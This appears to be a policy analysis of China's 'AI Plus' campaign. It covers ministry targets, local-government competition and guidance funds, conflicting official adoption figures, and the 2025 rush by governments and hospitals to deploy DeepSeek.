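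Officials then respond in whatever way their positions allow. Sheehan collected examples of projects that followed the national AI plan of 2017, which did not have to name any of them. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people through security cameras. An engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there.

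Companies and investors then move into the field because they expect subsidies, public contracts and fast growth. Sheehan thinks this private rush did more for earlier technologies than the subsidies themselves. Many of the projects are wasteful, but the campaign can still be worthwhile if the technology has enough uses and some projects succeed on a large scale.

The mechanism therefore needs officials who can afford to respond and investors who believe them. If either is missing, the call produces speeches and pilot projects but little lasting use. It also does not separate useful projects from useless ones, since an official can get credit for announcing either.

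### Why AI Plus is harder than Internet Plus

The name AI Plus comes from Internet Plus, the 2015 campaign to bring internet services into traditional industries. Geopolitechs points out that AI was only the eleventh sub-item in that plan. Internet Plus connected existing businesses to online services. A restaurant joined a delivery platform, or a taxi driver joined a ride-hailing app, but the food and the car stayed the same. AI Plus should change how organisations produce things and make decisions.

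This makes the new campaign more ambitious and slower to carry out. In 2015 a nail salon could quickly start taking orders and payments on a phone. A factory that wants an AI agent to plan production has to connect it to its machines and records, check its decisions and retrain its staff. Sheehan writes that such work needs either skilled engineers inside the company or many specialised start-ups, and China was short of funding for those start-ups when the campaign began.

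His figures, from the Chinese data provider ITJuzi, show that private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at about $25 billion in 974 deals and fell to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. By early September 2025, investors had made 507 deals that year, worth only $5.7 billion, compared with around $100 billion in the rest of the world. Investors had also become wary of government priorities after years of unpredictable policy. These figures describe conditions at the start of the campaign, so they cannot show how investors responded to it.

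There are also reasons for optimism. The richest and most technologically advanced cities still have money, and Chinese robotics companies work close to the factories that might buy from them. Sheehan also suggests that investors had been waiting for a clear sign of official approval, because the CAC had in effect blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023. Document No. 11 was the clearest sign of approval so far.

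On balance, Sheehan leaned towards pessimism. He expects plans of this kind to have most of their effect in the first two years or so, which for AI Plus end in August 2027. If China spreads AI successfully over five to ten years, he would credit an economic recovery, technology that is cheaper and easier to use, and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs. Internet Plus may also have worked partly for such reasons. He increasingly sees the technology boom of 2010 to 2020 as a product of the general economic boom at least as much as a cause of it.

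### How ministries made the target countable

The ministries responded quickly. The NDRC and the National Energy Administration issued the plan for energy, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), within weeks of Document No. 11 and sent it to provincial planning offices and centrally owned companies. The two agencies want energy companies to use AI to predict equipment failures, balance renewable power with demand, and replace people in dangerous jobs in coal mines and offshore drilling.

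Eight government bodies issued the manufacturing plan, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which MIIT posted online on 7 January. They include the agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies and the CAC, the main AI regulator, which has thus endorsed a drive to increase AI adoption. The plan also encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what companies pay for computing power and AI models. On the same day, MIIT released a separate plan for industrial networks, described in Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026).

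The education plan followed in April 2026. The Ministry of Education issued it with four other bodies, including the NDRC and MIIT (教育部, 2026). The Chinese government's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* covers uses ranging from deciding where to build schools to monitoring teachers and students in class. Its overall goals for 2030, such as an AI education system for all stages of schooling, are qualitative.

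In August 2026 MIIT told regions to survey and set up records of local AI service providers, the companies that install AI for others, Global Times reported. MIIT also wants to explore rewarding the first buyers of new AI services and compensating buyers whose projects fail. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that these providers can serve customers who could not afford to build their own systems.

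The software plan came on 11 September. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) presents it as the latest in a series of moves to spread AI through the economy. Wang Weiwei of MIIT said at the ministry's press conference that day that the industry was well placed to use AI but had not yet integrated it deeply or widely enough (张, *软件产业迎利好*, 2026). On 2 December, the housing ministry and other authorities added guidelines on AI in city management, encouraging local authorities to seek venture and private capital to pay for the projects (Xinhua, *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI*, 2026).

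| Plan | Deadline | Main goals with a number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least 5 specialised large models, at least 10 demonstration projects, 100 uses to explore, 100 technical standards | NDRC |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical uses, 100 datasets, 1,000 benchmark companies | MIIT |
| AI service providers | End of 2027 | 3,000 companies nationally, at least 100 in each province with a national pilot zone | Global Times |
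| Industrial networks | 2028 | Upgrades at 50,000 or more companies | Xinhua |
| Software | 2028 | AI coding tools in 20,000 larger software companies, 100 upgrade projects, 100 benchmark agent applications, at least 5 open-source projects | 张 |
| Education | 2030 | None among the overall goals | Chinese government |
| City management | 2030 | None reported; "a number of" flagship projects | Xinhua |

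The ministries replaced a target that nobody could measure with targets they can meet and report. All the numbers in the table are counts of companies, products and projects, with no total to compare them with. China has hundreds of thousands of factories, so MIIT could reach 1,000 agents and 1,000 benchmark companies while most manufacturers used no agents. Adding up the counts wouldn't show whether the country has reached 70 percent either.

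Officials can meet some of these targets with little new activity. MIIT plans to select 1,000 benchmark manufacturers and can choose companies that were already advanced. A province can move towards its target of 100 service providers by registering companies already in business. Software companies also have strong commercial reasons to use AI coding tools, so many of the 20,000 would probably adopt them without a government plan.

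Measures that change costs are more likely to speed up adoption. Suppose a company considers an AI project that costs 1 million yuan and has a 40 percent chance of failing completely. Its expected loss is 400,000 yuan. If the local government covers half of any loss, the company's expected loss falls to 200,000 yuan, and a project that looked too risky may become worthwhile. But the company then has less reason to check the system carefully beforehand, because the public pays for part of its mistakes.

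The manufacturing plan also calls for a system of metrics to monitor and evaluate the use of AI. MIIT and the other authorities wrote this four months after the State Council set its percentage targets, which suggests that no satisfactory system existed when the targets were set. The plan also warns against "rat race" competition, in which too many similar companies fight over the same business. The authorities evidently knew that this can happen when many officials respond to one call at the same time.

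### Safety in the ministry plans

The ministries are more specific about safety than the State Council was. In the manufacturing plan, they call for research on protecting industrial models from attack, detecting deepfakes and reducing hallucinations. They also want guidelines for companies to report AI risks and share information about them. If one factory found that an agent misread a certain type of sensor, it could then warn others before they had the same problem. The ministries set numerical targets for agents, datasets and benchmark companies, but not for any of these safety tasks.

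The software plan makes safety one of its tasks. 崔 (2026) reports in *“人工智能+软件”专项行动实施方案印发* that Wang Weiwei said the ministry wanted to introduce safety requirements alongside the new tools. For finished products, the emphasis is on controllable behaviour and on being able to trace what the software did. Traceability would help investigators after an accident, but it prevents accidents only if somebody checks the records in time and can stop the system.

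These requirements matter more because MIIT wants agents that can connect to a company's existing systems and operate them, as Zhu Min of a research institute for the electronics industry explained at the press conference. A manager can ignore bad advice from an agent that can only read a production schedule, but if the agent can change the schedule, the same error can stop a production line. For core industrial processes, the plan asks for reliable agents whose behaviour people can verify, but 张 reports no required failure rate or test.

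### The leadership's instructions of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued joint opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth through advanced technology. An NDRC official said the opinions turn Xi's statements on the subject into 19 tasks, according to the National Law Review (2026). One of the tasks is to carry out AI Plus in full. This gave the campaign the explicit backing of the Party leadership, whereas Document No. 11 had come from the State Council alone.

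The opinions also contain a better measure of success than the penetration rate. Their core indicator is total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital cannot explain. A factory that makes more goods with the same workers and machines raises productivity even if it counts as only one adopter, while buying a laptop with unused AI functions raises the device-based penetration rate but not productivity. However, the leaders ask for a "significant increase" without giving a figure, and a local official cannot easily show how much one AI project added to productivity.

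On safety, the opinions call for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The State Council asked for the same three systems more than a year earlier, in item 14 of Document No. 11. The repetition may mean that officials had made little progress, or only that the drafters reused an approved phrase, but neither explanation would show that the systems work.

A week later, on 16 October, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting where officials heard a report on the progress of AI Plus. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) gives no figures from that report. The officials called for further efforts, including more joint research between suppliers and users of AI, more testing of applications before wide use, stronger risk assessment, and different measures for different industries.

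The request for different measures could be useful, because errors in a shopping assistant and in a chemical plant call for different checks. But ministries still have to decide which assessments to require, who should carry them out and whether a bad result stops a project. The leadership had asked for stronger risk assessment without slowing down the campaign.

### Are the targets only signals?

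Sheehan calls the percentages "more gestural than actual." He thinks they have little effect on how officials carry out the policy, and that the signal and the reaction to it are what matter. If he is right, the 70 percent target is not an order, and the lack of a safety target may not mean much, since a symbolic safety target might change as little as the adoption one.

But under his own theory, the signal is very powerful. Officials cannot tell from Document No. 11 what rate a city must reach, but they can easily tell that the leadership wants more AI soon. The ministries' plans support this reading. Within sixteen months of a supposedly symbolic target, the ministries had produced lists of agents, companies and projects with their own deadlines. This is good evidence that the call reached the ministries, but much weaker evidence about the factories and hospitals where people have to make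 the systems work.

If officials act on signals, they should also notice the calls for risk assessment, but the two signals reward different things. An official who installs 50 agents can report all 50, while one who tests them first, finds ten unsafe and delays those can report only 40 and can't show any accidents the delay prevented. Counting completed safety tests would give the second official something more to report, but it could also encourage quick, superficial tests.

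A safety signal can work without a numerical target if people expect punishment for ignoring it. The crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 had no percentage target, yet it drastically changed their behaviour. So the lack of a safety target in AI Plus would matter less if officials expected to lose their posts after a serious AI accident. Document No. 11 sets no such penalty, but it also sets none for missing the adoption target, so officials have to guess what their superiors will reward or punish in both cases.

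The vague definition of adoption may even prevent some hasty deployment. Suppose a city is at 60 percent in the autumn of 2027. If devices count, it can reach the target by helping firms buy new computers, which is wasteful but mostly harmless. If only agents in production count, it has to push hundreds of firms to install them within a few months, and those agents would be running machines before anyone had tested them properly.

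## Why local governments compete for AI companies

Local officials want AI companies mainly because attracting them may help an official win promotion and because the companies may bring taxes, jobs and demand for land. Scholars have argued for about twenty years over how much promotion matters. The question matters for AI Plus because Document No. 11 has no budget and leaves much of the spending to provinces and cities.

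### The promotion tournament

The Party appoints Chinese governors and mayors, and each level of the hierarchy assesses the leaders one level below. According to the theory of the promotion tournament, officials of the same rank compete for promotion on measurable results, above all economic growth. If so, a governor would have a personal reason to build up whatever industry promises the fastest growth during his term.

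The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which covers the top leaders of China's provinces between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average performance over a leader's whole term mattered more than performance in any one year.

Later researchers have often failed to find the same pattern. *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?* (Pang, Keng and Zhang, 2023) lists ten tests of the theory. Three found that growth in output or revenue helped leaders win promotion, five found no significant effect, and two found an effect only among county leaders. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China*, Wiebe (2021) repeated the main studies of prefectures, the level between province and county.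 He concluded that their positive results came from data errors or did not hold under reasonable changes to the statistical models.

Li and Zhou's own result has the same problem. Su and Tao (2024) report in *Meritocracy or Patronage?* that Tao and others could not reproduce it in 2010 after fixing some errors in the data. Su and Tao then studied provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020 and found that faster growth did not improve their chances of promotion in any part of that period, but having worked with the country's top leader did. In an average year, 16.7 percent of the leaders with such a connection won promotion, compared with 10 percent of the others, although the connected leaders' provinces grew slightly more slowly. They also compared the same officials before and after the top leader changed, so fixed differences in ability cannot explain the advantage.

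Even a real link between growth and promotion would not prove that officials work harder because of it. Pang and colleagues measured effort by how much prefecture governments spent and borrowed between 2000 and 2015, and found that neither the number of openings nor a leader's own chances of promotion made a significant difference. Based on their fieldwork, they suggest that officials also seek promotion through personal ties, displays of loyalty and even bribes, which take time and money that could otherwise go toward performance.

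None of these studies looked at AI projects, and AI might differ from growth in general. A mayor who opens an AI centre shows loyalty to the leadership's priorities as well as competence, and a patronage system could reward that loyalty. But the connections Su and Tao measured come from at least a year of working together, which an AI project cannot create afterwards. Sheehan's view that officials can expect faster promotion for acting on a central signal is still plausible, but the promotion data give it little support above the county level, and counties are the governments least able to finance a frontier laboratory.

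If local officials compete for promotion on AI results, what they report may matter more than what they achieve. *The Limits of Meritocracy* examines how Chinese mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. One explanation is that their superiors wanted to reward merit but underestimated how easily mayors could misreport. AI adoption would be even easier to exaggerate than birth figures, since nobody has published a method for calculating the penetration rate.

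### Taxes, jobs and land

Local leaders need revenue for schools and roads whether or not they expect to be promoted. A 1994 tax reform shifted revenue from local governments to the central government, and Wiebe cites an argument that local leaders pursued growth to make up for the loss. He argues that the theory that officials compete for promotion is not needed to explain China's growth, but he does not claim that the revenue explanation is right.

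Land was the other big source of money. Chinese cities sell the right to use urban land, and Sheehan writes that this "basically printed money" for them during the long housing boom. Those sales have since fallen, and tax revenue has hardly grown since 2021. Cities therefore have more reason to look for companies that will pay taxes, but less money to attract them.

The fiscal motive should make some AI companies more welcome than others. A robot factory needs land, employs many workers and pays tax on what it sells. A laboratory that trains a frontier model may occupy a few floors of an office tower and lose money for years. A mayor who needs revenue soon would probably prefer the factory, unless the laboratory is famous enough to attract other companies. Local competition for revenue would help companies that apply AI or build hardware more than those trying to catch up with the best American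 models.

The two motives are hard to tell apart because either can lead a mayor to build the same industrial park. A useful test would be to compare officials who have passed the age limit for promotion with their younger colleagues. If the older officials courted AI companies just as eagerly, the desire for promotion could not be the main reason.

### What cities and provinces offer

Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province next to Shanghai, presented its own AI Plus plan in January 2026. The plan copies the national target of 90 percent adoption by 2030 and adds a goal for the province's AI industry to exceed 1 trillion yuan by the same year, according to Xinhua's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026). In 2017, the State Council set 1 trillion yuan as the 2030 target for the whole country's core AI industry. Jiangsu's goal is also more than 80 percent of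 the national total of 1.2 trillion yuan reported in 2026, so the province probably uses a broader definition of the industry.

Jiangsu's adoption target may also differ from the national one. In Xinhua's English report, the 90 percent target covers smart terminals and devices, with no mention of AI agents. The omission could be a loose translation, but if the Chinese plan also leaves out agents, Jiangsu has chosen an easier target.

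Some local governments have created departments just for AI. Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, set up a municipal AI bureau in September 2025, a few weeks after Document No. 11. Zhuhai and the Haizhu district of Guangzhou followed in December, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*, and Shenzhen's Longgang district has a similar agency. Wenzhou's bureau writes the city's AI plans and coordinates its computing and data infrastructure. Haizhu's is supposed to attract leading companies and find fields where they can try out their products, such as fashion design and connected cars.

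A single office can save a lot of time for a company that would otherwise need separate approvals from the industry, data and transport departments. But the bureau's staff also have to justify its existence, and the easiest way is to count companies. Haizhu already claims more than 200 model and algorithm projects and nearly 8,000 "AI-related" enterprises, which is so many for one district that the definition is probably very broad.

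Haizhu also announced a computing centre, linked to a plan to put computers on satellites. Its first phase would provide about 100 petaflops, a measure of computing speed. If the figure refers to the number format usually used to train AI, this is roughly the speed of a hundred high-end Nvidia chips. That could help local start-ups adapt existing models, but it is far too small to train a frontier model.

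Computing vouchers and free offices are simpler offers, and they affect a company differently. If a start-up spends 2 million yuan a year on computing and 500,000 yuan on rent, a voucher covering 30 percent of its computing costs saves it 600,000 yuan, and a free office saves it 500,000. Only the voucher makes each additional experiment cheaper, so the start-up will probably run more of them if it gets the voucher. The free office may still suit the city better, because giving away an office that would otherwise stand empty costs almost nothing. In 2026 some local governments also offered subsidies related to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

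Governments also buy about $5.6 billion of AI products a year, according to *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). But an order only helps a young company if the city pays on time, and many cities are short of cash.

Other mayors would like to repeat the success of Hangzhou, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and the robot maker Unitree. Sheehan lists it with Beijing and Shanghai as a hub for software-focused AI start-ups. But DeepSeek grew out of a private Hangzhou hedge fund, so its success is poor evidence that local subsidies work. The city also had a strong university and many engineers with experience at Alibaba. Other cities can match its free offices within a year, but building a similar pool of engineers takes much longer.

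### Governments as venture capitalists

Government guidance funds are state-backed investment funds meant to steer capital into favoured industries. They buy shares in companies, so a city can recover its money if a company succeeds. Local budgets supply much of the capital, partly from land sales, and state-owned firms and banks contribute too. By 2023, China had more than 1,800 of these funds, which aimed to raise $1.52 trillion, according to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026).

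A central reform encouraged cities to use government venture investment. A change to the Budget Law took effect in 2015 and made it harder for local governments to borrow outside their budgets. The State Council also banned them from setting their own subsidy rates. Cheng and colleagues compared cities that had relied heavily on subsidies with cities that had not. For each additional percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, its government venture investment rose by 0.4 percent after the reform. Cities that had relied more on subsidies had fewer new companies, but those companies started with more capital. These cities also produced more patents and attracted more private venture capital.

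This is some of the better evidence that the form of local support matters, because the reform came from the central government and affected cities to different degrees. But the results cover all industries, and starting capital is a rough measure of a company's quality. They also compare two kinds of local support, so they cannot show how Chinese companies would have done without any.

To study AI in particular, Beraja and colleagues combined investment databases with company registration records and identified 1,863 government funds. About 73 percent of the money went through other funds before it reached a company, so they traced ownership through up to four layers. In the decade to mid-2023, the government funds invested $912 billion, of which 23 percent, or roughly $210 billion, went to AI companies. Private funds invested a similar share, 21 percent, in AI.

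The $210 billion probably overstates what the state spent on developing AI. Beraja and colleagues used company registrations to identify 1.4 million AI firms, many of which must be ordinary software or equipment companies that mention AI in their business descriptions. The total averages about $21 billion a year, close to the $25 billion that Sheehan's data provider counted for private AI investment at its 2021 peak, but the two datasets almost certainly define AI companies differently.

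Private funds cluster in the wealthy coastal regions. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer regions have more of them per AI company. This could speed up AI if good founders live far from private investors, since China's restrictions on moving between regions make it harder for founders to move closer to them. But it could also keep engineers in places where they have few colleagues to learn from.

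Government funds tended to choose AI companies that had produced less software before the investment, but these companies then grew faster than those backed by private funds. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre for research on the Chinese economy, reports that software production at government-backed companies had grown 500 percent by 2023. Privately backed companies still produced more in total, according to the summary.

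High growth rates are easier to reach from a low starting point. A company that goes from 2 software products to 12 has grown by 500 percent, while a rival that goes from 10 to 40 has grown by only 300 percent but has more than three times as many products. The number of products is also weak evidence of their quality, and it doesn't show whether any of them is a frontier model. Local officials may also have known which companies were about to win public contracts, in which case the contracts could explain part of the growth.

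Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both government and private investment, 71 percent got the government money first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when the money came through another fund. Beraja and colleagues take this to mean that private investors value the government's choice as a sign of official support. If they are right, a small public investment can attract a larger private one and speed up AI development. But private funds may have been waiting for these companies to mature, and would have invested in some of them anyway.

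Stanford SCCEI concludes that it is unclear whether the funds are worth their cost. *Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* explains that they are hard to run well because private investors want profits, the central government wants to strengthen China against its rivals, and local leaders want to advance their careers. The funds are also harder to supervise than most local policies, because an inspector needs to understand the technology to tell a bad investment from an unlucky one.

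### Two cities and one company

Competition between cities can be wasteful for the cities as a group even when each mayor acts rationally. Suppose two similar cities want the same AI company, which would bring its host city taxes and other benefits worth 10 million yuan. Either city can spend 4 million yuan to prepare an office and a computing centre for the company, but must do so before the company decides where to go. If only one city spends the money, it gets the company. If both or neither do, each has an even chance.

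The table shows what a city can expect to gain, in millions of yuan:

| | The other city offers nothing | The other city subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| This city offers nothing | 5 | 0 |
| This city subsidises | 6 | 1 |

Each city expects to gain more by subsidising, whether the other city offers nothing (6 million yuan instead of 5 million) or also subsidises (1 million instead of nothing). Both therefore subsidise and expect to gain 1 million yuan each, although they would have gained 5 million each if neither had. One of them is also left with an office and a computing centre it built for a company that went elsewhere.

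Cities waste less if they pay only after the company arrives, as with a computing voucher. When both cities offer such a voucher, each has an even chance of gaining 10 million yuan and paying 4 million, for an average net gain of 3 million. Both still do worse than if neither had offered anything, but the city that loses the company doesn't pay for an empty building.

Mayors could promise each other not to subsidise companies, but each would gain by breaking the promise, so only a higher authority can enforce it. The central government tried something similar in 2014 when it banned locally set subsidy rates, but many cities moved their money into venture funds instead.

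### When bidding speeds up AI

So far, the example assumes that the company would do the same work in either city, with or without a subsidy, so the competition affects only where it works. The same is true when an existing company moves its headquarters for a better offer. The new city reports another AI company, but the total number in China stays the same, and the move may delay the engineers' work by a few weeks.

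AI advances faster if the subsidy changes what the company does. A start-up that is short of cash may use free computing to finish a product a year earlier. In the example, competition would leave the two cities better off only if their support raised the company's value to its host from 10 million yuan to more than 18 million, or to more than 14 million with vouchers. The company also might not exist without the subsidy, which is most likely in places with few private investors.

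The central government may be happy with a result that is bad for the cities. If the subsidy leads to a better model that companies throughout China can use, most of the benefit goes to people outside the host city, and neither mayor would count it. The competition could then speed up AI even while both cities lose money. But Beijing could get the same result for less by giving the company the 4 million yuan itself, since the two cities together spend 8 million.

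Competition can also help by giving companies a choice. A developer that cannot get permission to test delivery robots in one city can go to another, and losing the company may make the first city more flexible. In *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*, Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025) argue that competition between specialised regional clusters for talent and capital has advanced Chinese AI, mainly in consumer services. Their evidence is qualitative, including interviews, and the literature they cite is mostly from 2019 or earlier, before today's large models.

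Their argument depends on regions specialising in different things, but Chinese officials often pursue similar policies in different regions. In *Leadership Rotations and the Convergence of Subnational Economic Policies in China*, Lu (2023) studied the annual work reports in which provincial governments set out their priorities, and found that leaders who move to a new province tend to choose economic policies similar to those in their previous one. A leader who built an AI park in a coastal province may therefore build another in an inland province that lacks the engineers to staff it.

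Local competition probably helps frontier capability less than it helps deployment. Cities can all succeed at helping local companies install AI in factories, because each city has its own factories. But when each city supports a company training a large model, they divide a limited supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers. Competition would help the frontier more if it moved those chips and researchers to the strongest laboratories, but mayors get no credit for sending them to another city.

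### Xi's question and the shortage of cash

In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained at a meeting on urban development that local governments kept proposing the same projects in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke*, which calls the public criticism unusually blunt. He had already warned local governments in March 2024 to develop new industries suited to local conditions and avoid bubbles.

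Electric vehicles and batteries show what he was worried about. China's electric car industry was using less than half of its production capacity. In energy storage, 26 of the 31 provinces had published targets for 2025, which together added up to more than twice the national target. The provinces' AI goals could lead to similar excess if many of them set targets as ambitious as Jiangsu's.

The leadership tried to restrain the competition. In the same month, the Party's top body for economic policy promised to regulate how local governments attract investment, and the State Council promised to curb "irrational competition" among makers of electric vehicles. In 2026, the manufacturing plan warned against "rat race" competition, and the central government coordinated computing capacity. This coordination is the most concrete step for AI, because Beijing can more easily check whether a city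 has built an unnecessary data centre than whether it has supported an unnecessary start-up.

But about six weeks after Xi's question, the State Council told every province in Document No. 11 to spread AI through its economy. The two messages can be compatible, because Xi asked whether every province should build an AI industry, while the main goal of AI Plus is for provinces to use AI. A poor inland province could do that by buying software from Hangzhou, but the software company pays most of its taxes in Hangzhou. A local leader who wants revenue or a visible achievement therefore has a reason to set up a local AI company, even when buying from elsewhere would spread AI faster and more cheaply.

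A lack of money may limit the duplication more effectively than a rebuke. Sheehan writes that some local governments have stopped paying employees and contractors, and that some have imposed new fines on businesses or demanded supposed back taxes. He cautions that these practices are not systematic and that outsiders see only glimpses of them. A city short of money is a risky customer. If a start-up delivers software worth 2 million yuan and waits two years for payment, it has in effect lent the city money it could have spent on engineers.

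Private investors had not filled the gap when AI Plus began. Based on Sheehan's figures, AI deals averaged about $11 million in 2025, up to early September, compared with $17 million in 2024 and almost $26 million in 2021. Deals of that size can support many small companies that install AI for others, which helps deployment, but they do much less for a laboratory that needs thousands of advanced chips.

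In the two-city example, if one city cannot afford the 4 million yuan subsidy, the other gets the company as the only bidder and gains 6 million yuan. A smaller offer might also be enough. The shortage of money reduces wasteful bidding, but the winners are cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen, which still have money and already have most of the engineers. This concentration could help frontier laboratories, because skilled people and computing power stay together. It is worse for deployment in poorer provinces, where companies may need a subsidy before they can try AI.

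## How much deployment the campaign has produced

Official figures for AI adoption in Chinese industry in 2026 range from about 10 percent to more than 80 percent. Officials counted different things in different groups of firms, so most of these figures cannot be compared with each other.

### What officials counted

The NDRC gives the highest figure. It put AI penetration in key industries at over 80 percent in July 2026, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026), and repeated the figure in December. The etnet report does not list the key industries or define penetration.

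MIIT's figure is much lower. On 7 July, the day of the etnet report, Gan Xiaobin of its science and technology department said that AI adoption among industrial firms "above designated size" had passed 30 percent, according to Yicai's *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (2026). The category covers firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million), so it includes many companies that most people would call small.

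Two weeks later, MIIT's chief engineer gave the same rate for manufacturers alone, which excludes mines and power companies (Yicai, *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026)). Global Times' English-language report, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026), applied the rate to "major large and medium-sized enterprises", which could include banks and supermarkets. MIIT was still using "over 30 percent" in December. These statements are consistent with an increase from 31 to 39 percent or with no increase.

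The NDRC and MIIT could both be right if the NDRC counts industries rather than firms. Suppose ten key industries have 100 firms each. If 38 firms in each of eight industries use AI, and none in the other two do, AI has reached 80 percent of the industries but only 304 of the 1,000 firms.

A state research centre published more precise figures in September. Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, report that the adoption rate for AI in manufacturers' "key scenarios", meaning important tasks, was 34.2 percent in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from a year earlier. At that pace the rate would pass 70 percent around the end of 2032, five years after the national target date. But the national target may use a different measure, so officials could still announce success in 2027.

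According to the same research centre, only 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers used large models. Much of the other AI in factories is probably older technology, such as cameras that detect scratches on steel, and some of it must have been there before AI Plus. The 10.6 percent figure is a closer measure of what the State Council wants to spread, because today's AI agents generally run on large models. But it may also include companies where a few people in marketing use a chatbot.

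| Rate | What it measures | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | "Penetration" in key industries | NDRC | etnet |
| 34.2% | Key tasks in manufacturing | State research centre | Ma and Wang |
| Over 30% | Larger industrial firms, or larger manufacturers | MIIT | Yicai |
| 10.6% | Larger manufacturers using large models | State research centre | Ma and Wang |

Many factories are not ready for more AI. Ma and Wang report that 69.5 percent of firms have digitised their production. The rest could not yet use an agent that plans production, because it needs digital records from the machines. Older factories would have to buy sensors and software first.

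Officials also count smart factories, which they grade by level. China had about 43,000 at the end of 2025, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*, and the NDRC counted more than 56,000 by November 2026. The growth is fast, but about four-fifths of the factories in the 2025 count were at the basic level, and a factory can receive a grade for equipment it already had.

Only 15 factories were at the top level in 2025. They used AI in more than 70 percent of their business scenarios, and one of them, a steelworks in Nanjing, ran 165 models on its production lines. The steelworks reported that 98.5 percent of orders were on time and that costs along its supply chain had fallen by 9 percent. AI seems to be of practical use there, but these are the company's own results, and officials chose the factory because it was unusually advanced.

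The 100 million smart devices companies shipped in the first half of 2026 are an even weaker measure of how much people use agents. Alibaba launched its package for building an agent into phones only in September, Global Times reports. Some phone makers may add such agents to older models through updates, but the phones' owners would still have to find a use for them.

### The DeepSeek rush of 2025

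Large numbers of local governments and state firms started installing AI months before the State Council set its adoption targets. By mid-February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1, district governments were using its models for jobs from proofreading documents to finding lost people, the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post reported in *DeepSeek drives AI adoption by local Chinese governments from Shenzhen to Kunshan* (2025).

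The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, observed that ports and the governments of Beijing and Shenzhen had adopted generative AI within two months of DeepSeek's release. The central government had not yet announced whether it would use DeepSeek, so local officials were acting without a direct order to install the model. However, the leadership had already announced AI Plus and was publicly honouring the company.

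DeepSeek's model probably mattered more than the campaign. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that the best models had previously been foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive for state institutions. DeepSeek was Chinese and open, so a city could run it on its own servers without sending documents to an outside company. State institutions might have rushed to adopt it even without AI Plus, although the rush would probably have been smaller if the leadership had ignored DeepSeek.

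Installing a model is much easier than changing how an office works. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had already warned that China was worse at spreading technology than its inventions suggested. He based this partly on the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies.

In his ChinAI newsletter *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding then translated a report on DeepSeek sales from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. State firms, local governments and the military mostly bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. According to *ChinAI*, Finadium's summary of the newsletter, the market for these machines had cooled significantly and the version with the full model was selling poorly. Customers were buying cheaper machines with smaller models instead.

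The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, so a machine needs several expensive AI chips just to hold the model. Smaller versions run on cheaper hardware but are less capable. They may be enough for an office that only wants to summarise documents, but checking complicated contracts probably requires the full version.

Ding's evidence is useful because sellers of these machines have little reason to understate demand. But sales do not measure use, since a city may run one machine all day or leave ten idle. Sheehan nevertheless treats Ding's article as a reality check on the rush, and adds that state-owned companies are not known for their technical talent. Ding's article also came too early to show what Document No. 11 achieved.

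### Hospitals moved quickly

By February 2025, close to 100 hospitals had also announced that they would use AI models, according to a media tally in a news report in the AI Incident Database. The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals were using DeepSeek for diagnosis and medical decisions by early March.

The Star's headline comes from an April 2025 paper in the medical journal JAMA, by a team that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine. The researchers warned that DeepSeek could produce plausible but false statements, with "substantial clinical risk". A doctor in a hurry might accept a wrong diagnosis because it sounds right. Shen, who covered the paper for the South China Morning Post, notes that checking every answer adds to clinicians' burden when time is short.

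The team also thought "social media discourse" was pressuring hospitals to install DeepSeek, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025). If so, public excitement explains some of the rush, and hospitals might have hurried even without political encouragement. But state media added to the excitement by praising hospitals that installed DeepSeek, so the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate.

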